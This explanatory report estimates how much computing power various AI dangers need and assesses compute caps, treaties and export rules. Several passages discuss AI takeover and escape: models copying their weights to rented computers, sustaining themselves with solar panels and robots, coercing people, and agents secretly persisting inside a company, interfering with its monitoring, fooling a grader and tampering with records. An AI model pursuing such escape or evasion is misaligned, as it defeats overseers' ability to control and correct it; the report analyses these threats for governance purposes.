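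An AI that copied its own weights to outside computers would be harder to stop, but it would need enough memory there to hold them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fit on 13 H100s or four of Nvidia's newer B300s. Renting 13 H100s costs about $800 a day. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, but the escaped copy wouldn't have to repeat its training.

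Some people doubt that a very powerful AI could find suitable machines, because the largest models need many chips with fast connections between them. Byrnes replies that running a model is less demanding than training one, and he expects future AI to need much less computing power. There are also plenty of chips outside the leading AI companies.

However, an escaped AI would have to keep its computers for months or years to achieve much. It would need income to rent them, or it would have to use stolen machines, whose owners might notice. Going unnoticed is harder on expensive chips, because owners watch a machine that earns thousands of dollars a month more closely than they watch an old office computer.

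### Work in bulk

Other dangers depend on having a lot of AI labour. A small group that wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who can refuse. AI workers might let the group manage without many of those people.

A few people can already direct a lot of work by AI agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day they worked themselves, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's prices. But the agents mostly wrote code, and someone had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours.

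Nobody knows how many AI workers it would take to seize a country. A million agents on a leading model would need between 600,000 and 3.3 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million in December 2025. Renting enough chips for a million agents would cost $36 million to $200 million a day, so only a leading AI company, a government or someone who had gained control of one could realistically run them. Whoever did so would also need soldiers or armed robots, because office agents can't replace those, however many there are.

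Cutting the world's chip supply might not make such a seizure less likely. The group needs more AI labour than its opponents have, so its share of the chips matters more than the total number. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years. If chips became scarcer and the richest buyers took most of them, control over AI labour could become even more concentrated.

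Replacing human workers altogether takes far more compute. The United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. Matching their hours would take 24 million agents running nonstop, which would need between 14 and 79 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Replacing workers in other countries would add several times as much compute, and physical jobs would need robots.

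The supply of agents is growing quickly, though probably not as quickly as before. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, but that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If growth in the total slows to that rate, capacity will still rise tenfold in about two years.

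More efficient models would need fewer chips per agent. Li and Bye calculate that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the hardware built from 2025 through 2027 could match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. They warn that there may not be enough customers. If AI companies used only a fifth of that hardware for paid work on leading models at current prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

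The table gives rough orders of magnitude for each scenario.

| Scenario | Training compute | H100-equivalents to run it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 novices getting laboratory advice | Unknown for a model that helps enough | 1 | Weeks or months |
| One copy of a trillion-weight model on outside computers | Unknown | 10 | Months or years |
| A cyberattack like that of July 2026 | Unknown | 10^3 | Days |
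| Daily messages to 100 million people | 5 × 10^26 FLOP or less, if 2025 models are good enough | 10^3 | Weeks or months |
| Seizure of power with a million agents | Unknown | 10^6 | Unknown |
| Replacement of 100 million office workers | Unknown | 10^7 to 10^8 | Permanent |
| Takeover by AI systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What a takeover needs besides chips

Estimates of how many chips AI systems would need to take over range from one, in Byrnes's scenario of a single AI that rebuilds an industry, to tens of millions, in Karnofsky's scenario of an army of AI copies. Much of the disagreement is about logistics.

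An AI that defeated every army could still lose its electricity, because people run the power stations, repair the cables, and make and deliver spare parts. One of Byrnes's critics argued in an online debate with him that this makes a sudden takeover self-defeating. An attack that disrupted the economy enough to disempower people would also stop the industries that AI depends on. The critic expects that the electricity grid would then fail within days and the AI would run out of power within about two weeks.

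He accepts that AI might eventually invent technology that frees it from human supply chains. But he thinks this would take at least a year of real-world experiments, during which people could discover what was happening. If so, AI would have to take over much of the economy before it could safely attack anyone, and that would take a great many chips as well as robots.

Byrnes replies that an AI on modest hardware could power itself from solar panels. These last around 30 years, and a chip can last for decades if a robot keeps it cool and free of dust. The AI could collect more chips from houses and abandoned data centres, so it would have plenty of time before it needed to make new ones. Its first chip factory could be much simpler than today's, because it could use machines too slow to be profitable for a human company. The critic agrees that an AI with its own power supply could rebuild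 industry this way, though slowly and painfully.

Whether this could happen depends on how much computing power each AI needs. In a sunny place, a large solar panel averages about 70 watts over day and night. An H100 that draws 700 watts would need ten panels and some batteries, which two robots could probably manage. An AI that needed 100 H100s, as Dalrymple's estimate for the brain implies, would need 1,000 panels. One that needed 10^20 FLOP/s would need a million panels, not counting those needed for cooling, and two robots could not maintain that many.

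An AI could avoid these problems by keeping people alive and at work. Byrnes points out that Joseph Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, and he asks why an AI couldn't do something similar by paying, persuading and threatening people. His critic answers that Stalin already held a powerful post, took years to defeat his rivals, and didn't have to build an industry from nothing. The critic expects any AI takeover to be similarly gradual. The need for factories and power stations therefore protects people well against a sudden attack, but much less against an AI that slowly gains control of the people who run them.

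The AI might not have to leave its developer's data centres. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), an investigator of the July attack describes how a group of agents could secretly keep itself running inside an AI company, interfere with the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the group. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents might come to control the development of its future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too.

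A shortage of chips would give little protection here, because the company would buy the chips and pay for the electricity itself. In late August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden group like this within six months. That is her personal judgement, and starting such a group is far less than taking over. The July agents were also trying to fool an automatic grader and made little effort to hide from people.

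### Expensive chips and well-equipped defenders

High prices protect best against dangers that need a lot of chips. Prices should stay high for some time, since Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. If rental prices doubled, the July attack would still cost less than $1 million, while running a million agents could cost up to $400 million a day.

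Governments also track where advanced chips go, but many chips evade their controls. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips' worth of compute into China. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips went there through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, at least 50 times as many as the July attack would have needed. Controls that let this many through can slow a country's AI industry, but they can't stop a determined group from getting a few thousand chips.

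Defenders can use AI too, and they usually have far more computing power than criminals. A software company can search its own programs for weaknesses before attackers do, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. Stewart cites data showing that the number of cyber incidents stayed flat after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. This is mildly encouraging, but the data cover only a few months, and victims don't notice or report every attack. Computing power helps defenders less against biological attacks, because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute vaccines.

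Computing power helps defenders only if they use it. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the July attack as unsafe, but the agents were in a test environment. Checking what agents have done can also be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI services to study some 1,300 agents, or about $300 each. That is as much as the highest estimate above for renting the attackers' chips. The AI systems that helped them were often unreliable and missed some cases of agents tampering with their own records. Routine monitoring should cost much less than a detailed investigation, though it will probably miss more.

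Imperfect monitoring can still work well if an attacker gets only one chance. Suppose a defence blocks 93% of attempts. A criminal who can try 50 times without being punished has a 97% chance of getting through at least once, while an AI that its developer shuts down after one blocked attempt has only a 7% chance. If the AI had already copied itself to rented computers, its developer could no longer shut it down, and it could keep trying as the criminal does.

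## Could a deliberate cap on computing power keep AI below the dangerous level?

The chip industry already supplies more compute than some dangerous uses of AI need, and physics allows far more. Governments could still set a lower cap by law. To protect anyone, the cap would have to start below the danger threshold and stay below it as algorithms improve, and nearly everyone who owns a lot of chips would have to obey it.

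### Why governments would regulate chips

Compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, partly because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues add that large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide, and that inspectors can count both the chips and the operations they perform.

Once a model is trained, it is much harder to control because it can run on a few processors. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks a cap has to prevent anyone from training dangerous models.

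Regulators want to limit what a model can do, and compute is only a substitute for that. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, but a developer can calculate in advance how many operations (FLOP) the training will take.

### Limits on training, clusters and factories

The best-known threshold in force is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can change the number. The threshold is not a cap, because the Act allows training above it if the developer meets its duties. Grok 4's training used about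 50 times as much compute.

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a real cap. The United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

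Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute of models near the leading edge in August 2025, such as DeepSeek's V3. They expect models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they want a margin for error. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty can't recall those models, so it bans training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

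The treaty also limits how much training people could do in secret. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an undeclared cluster that size could therefore reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Declared data centres could keep running existing models, while inspectors checked that nobody used the chips for banned training.

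Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. This would make it harder for a country to stockpile chips, leave the treaty and race ahead.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give numbers are by MIRI, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre.

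| Proposal | Bans training above | Compared with Grok 4 | Bans clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 1/500 | No ban, but inspection above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 1/50 | Not specified |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 2 times | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 2 times | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

Miotti's limit on clusters is much stricter than his limit on training. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's larger cluster would need less than ten months.

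The training limits differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows where the danger threshold lies. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to find a level of hardware that is safe whatever software it runs. Its author is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, can't run a dangerous AI, because an ordinary person's vocabulary wouldn't fit in its memory without compression. He is equally confident that one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, which is about two trillion times as fast, could run one. He can say little with confidence about hardware between the two.

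He suspects that a machine as fast as IBM's Watson of 2011 would be dangerous with current methods. Watson performed about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a modern gaming card. If he is right, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is 200 times too high. He would set the legal limit a thousand times below the danger level, because people can connect many small computers. A government that wanted that much certainty would have to take away most of the world's computers.

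### A fixed cap gets weaker every year

Suppose the cap starts at a safe level. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a regulator who wants to hold effective compute constant has to lower the cap to

*cap after t years = original cap ÷ g^t*

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cap must fall to 1/81 of its original level after four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it must fall to about 1/1,300. The limit on unmonitored clusters must fall just as fast, because a small cluster can do more each year. The table applies these rates to MIRI's limits and adds Patel and Han's slower rate for public methods at small scale.

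| Efficiency gain per year | Training cap after four years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Cluster limit after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 months | 2.6 H100s |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 days | 0.2 H100s |
| 6-fold | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 13 hours | 0.01 H100s |

A high-end gaming card is about a twelfth as fast as an H100. The cluster limit would fall to the level of one such card in just under five years at the threefold rate and in three years at the sixfold rate. Regulators would then have to inspect people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong.

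*Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that compute limits low enough to block several kinds of attack with small AI models would also seriously disrupt harmless work. It compares the compute needed for the attacks with the compute needed for common business and academic jobs, such as transcribing phone calls, filtering spam and predicting protein shapes.

A strict cap would probably slow the progress that undermines it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many past gains appeared only in large models, researchers who can't train large models will miss some future gains. Patel and Han's rate may therefore be a better estimate for the early years of a cap than the threefold or sixfold rate.

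But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to two years of progress at the usual rate. After another discovery like that, regulators might not realise that their cap was too high until someone had trained a dangerous model under it.

For this reason, MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because people can come up with ideas without a data centre. Barnett warns that interviewing researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

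The AI researcher Sara Hooker, by contrast, thinks the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changeable that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Her criticism applies most strongly to thresholds written permanently into law. But MIRI's treaty lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change.

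### Longer thinking, scattered clusters and hidden chips

Even if a cap on training compute is lowered on schedule, developers have other ways to make AI more capable. They can run a small model for longer on each problem, or run it a thousand times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this a loophole separate from better algorithms, because it can match a leading model's performance with no extra training compute. Developers can also distil a larger model into a smaller one, or adapt an existing model with less than 1% of its original training compute.

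Barnett thinks the danger from longer thinking may be manageable if such thinking takes a lot of compute, since only large, monitored clusters could do it. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were running, not just whether they were being used for training. But *Beyond Training* points out that efficiency gains weaken this kind of monitoring too. A job that needs a whole data centre today may later run on a few unmonitored chips.

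Someone could also train one large model on many small clusters in different places. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million. If they worked together perfectly, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a week. Slow internet connections make this difficult, but even at a tenth of that speed, the clusters would need less than two and a half months.

MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent this by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, since a small memory makes it harder for each cluster to hold its part of a large model. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though a skilled team might disguise them. These measures should stop amateurs but are less likely to stop a government's secret programme.

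Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. A developer running 290 hidden H100s at 40% of their rated speed could break the 10^24 limit in 100 days. With 1% of the AI chips that existed in January 2026, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about the same time.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect data centres with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A treaty could account for 99% of all chips and still fail, because the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world's total.

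The strictest caps are the hardest to enforce. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would require inspectors to find only very large groups of chips, but it would allow models bigger than any that exist. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would leave a much larger safety margin, but someone could evade it with a few hundred smuggled chips.

### Does slowing chips make a later jump larger?

A cap might only delay the danger and then make it arrive all at once. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that building AGI sooner could be safer, partly because it would leave less of a "compute overhang". Progress would then be more gradual, and people would have more time to learn from each step.

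This argument applies to a cap on training that does not limit chip production. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP for four years while the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. After four years, the stock is 39 times as large. If the ban then collapses, a developer with the same share of the world's chips that xAI used for Grok 4 can train a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 20,000 times the largest run the ban allowed.

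Limiting chip production makes the later jump in training compute smaller. If production also stops for those four years, the jump is only 500-fold, from 10^24 FLOP back to the size of Grok 4's run.

A limit on chip production still leaves one kind of overhang, because idle factories can restart and others can switch from phone chips to AI chips, as far as memory and packaging allow. New algorithms could also accumulate while chips were scarce. Fewer would accumulate if researchers need large experiments to find them, because the shortage would then slow the search for algorithms too.

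Governments could also raise a cap gradually. If they doubled it every six months, the 20,000-fold increase would take about seven years. The sudden jump would happen only if the agreement broke down, for example because one country left and started training.

Such a country could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days if it had the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025, again assuming 40% of rated speed. Scher and colleagues accept that this leaves others little time to react. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling in order to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of punishment instead.

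### Gwern's case for controlling factories

Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law*, written years before the current treaties, argues that governments could delay some kinds of AI through a more drastic measure, regulating chip factories. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Gwern points out that a network is easiest to control where everything passes through a few points, and that chips pass through very few factories. About 20 companies could make chips with the 130 nm process, which was advanced around 2001, but only five could make them at 22 nm a decade later. One reason is the rising cost of a leading factory, from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion by 2010, with estimates of $20 billion or more for TSMC's later ones.

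Gwern argues that regulation would still achieve its aim if it drove chipmakers to build many small factories in secret, because those factories would make fewer, more expensive chips. He says large factories dominate because they are far cheaper per chip and because companies learn from making huge numbers of chips. He thinks governments could shut down or even destroy the large factories, but terrorists probably couldn't.

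The industry has since become even more concentrated. Regulators may also be able to act more precisely than Gwern imagined. According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips because they have far more high-bandwidth memory and circuits built to multiply grids of numbers. A government could therefore limit AI chips without closing the factories that supply phones.

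But controlling factories does nothing about the chips already in use. It would have worked much better in 2010 than now, when the world has millions of AI chips.

Gwern was also writing about a different kind of AI, mainly brain emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The estimates he cites of the computing power this needs range from 10^18 FLOP/s, or a thousand H100s, to 10^43. He expects that AI with better algorithms might need much less. Slower chips would then delay brain emulation the most and make it more likely that the first human-level AI is designed from scratch. He assumes for the sake of argument that someone wants this result, without claiming that it would be good, and warns that slower economic growth would itself cause deaths.

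### Could a cap allow only the dangerous kind?

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* argues that a cap on computing power could be worse than none if it allows an AGI but not an ethical one. Let *H* be the least hardware that can run an AGI and *E* the least that can run an ethical one. An ethical AGI is still an AGI, so *E* can't be smaller than *H*. It is probably larger, because an ethical AGI has to work out how to avoid harming anyone, while an unethical one can take whatever atoms it wants without checking whether someone is using them.

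A cap below *H* prevents AGI altogether, and a cap above *E* allows both ethical and unethical AGI. With a cap between *H* and *E*, people can build only unethical AGI. A regulator who lowers the cap to make AI safer might therefore make it more dangerous, by moving the cap from above *E* to between *H* and *E*.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that the gap is wide. The author accepts that the gap could vanish if ethics comes almost automatically with intelligence or takes little extra hardware. One commenter thinks the gap is irrelevant because an ethical superintelligence is very unlikely to arise by luck, whatever the hardware.

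A cap inside the gap also still makes AGI harder to build. Suppose that without a cap someone is certain to build one, with probability *p* that it is ethical. The chance of disaster is 1 − *p*. With a cap in the gap, let *q* be the probability that someone builds an AGI anyway, which will be unethical. The cap increases the danger only if

*q > 1 − p*

The author uses the example of a 10% chance (*p*) of surviving a randomly created superintelligence. The cap then does harm only if someone has more than a 90% chance of building an AGI in spite of it. For an optimist who puts *p* at 90%, that threshold falls to 10%. The argument should therefore worry people who think AI will probably turn out well, and they have the least reason to want a cap.

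Another commenter notes that the hardware needed for an ethical AGI should fall as researchers learn to make AI safe. The author replies that he means the least hardware any technology could ever need, which doesn't change. But regulators have to deal with the methods people actually have. If safe AI takes ten times as much compute as unsafe AI, and both become three times more efficient each year, a fixed cap will allow only the unsafe kind for about two years. If safe AI takes just 20% more, that period is two months. Safety research during a cap can shorten the period further.

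### Who controls the chips

A government that can decide who trains AI has a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues list this among the main risks of regulating compute. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China could each veto any training run above 10^22 FLOP in any member country. Either government could use its veto to protect its own companies or to deny AI to its critics.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that it can control, they expect one to ten people to end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They also think limited powers and public reporting would make abuse less likely. Their reply is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. If it is many decades away, the treaty concentrates power now to prevent a concentration that may not happen for a long time.

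Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy and reviewing the controls regularly. These safeguards are sensible, but the cap would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. After enough progress, regulators would have to either monitor small computers or give up the cap.

Some critics think chip policy matters less than governments suppose. They argue that new factories take years to build, so a policy on where to build them will come too late if dangerous AI arrives soon. If it arrives much later, rival countries will have had time to build their own factories. Smugglers will also supply anyone who pays enough, so a ban raises the price of chips more than it limits who can get them.

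Supporters of export controls answer that restricting chip sales can affect a country's AI models within about two years, and restricting chipmaking machines within about five. They also say that imperfect controls can preserve a lead over a rival. That is a good reply if the goal is to stay ahead, but the critics have a stronger case if the goal is to keep everyone below a strict threshold, because then even small leaks matter. The critics are mostly talking about chip production, though. An enforceable cap on training would take effect as soon as inspectors reached the data centres.

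### Steps in 2026

No major government appears to have capped the total compute a developer may use. The closest US measure is a planned rule on chip exports. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that exporters may need a licence to send AI chips to foreign data centres that could serve companies from China, Russia and 20 other countries. The rule would apply to data centres with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. According to Minval Politika's *США ужесточают экспорт микрочипов в страны повышенного риска*, the rule is meant to stop those companies from using American chips to build superintelligent models.

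The rule would limit who can use the chips, but American developers could still use as many as they like. It would also allow fairly large models. A data centre with 750 H100s, just small enough to be exempt, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days and 10^25 in just over a year.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further by requiring companies to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The head of the department would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold as technology improved. This would solve the problem of a fixed number in law by giving one official a great deal of power. In November 2026 it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill.

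Other proposals would limit how AI companies divide up their chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, which would discourage them from using it to improve their models in secret.

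Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company use no more than 15% of its compute to make AI more capable, and that independent auditors check this. They roughly estimate that such a limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to agree on stronger measures.

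Limits on the share of compute that companies devote to research on more capable AI are easier to introduce than a treaty, since the companies keep their chips and can earn more from customers. But the compute available for this research can still grow as a company's total grows. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to the research. Lowering the share to 15% cuts the amount to about a quarter. If the company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the research is back to its original amount of compute in about 19 months.

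An international limit looks further away. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the industry control the pace of AI development. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within days because he wanted America to stay ahead of China. Amodei conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify.
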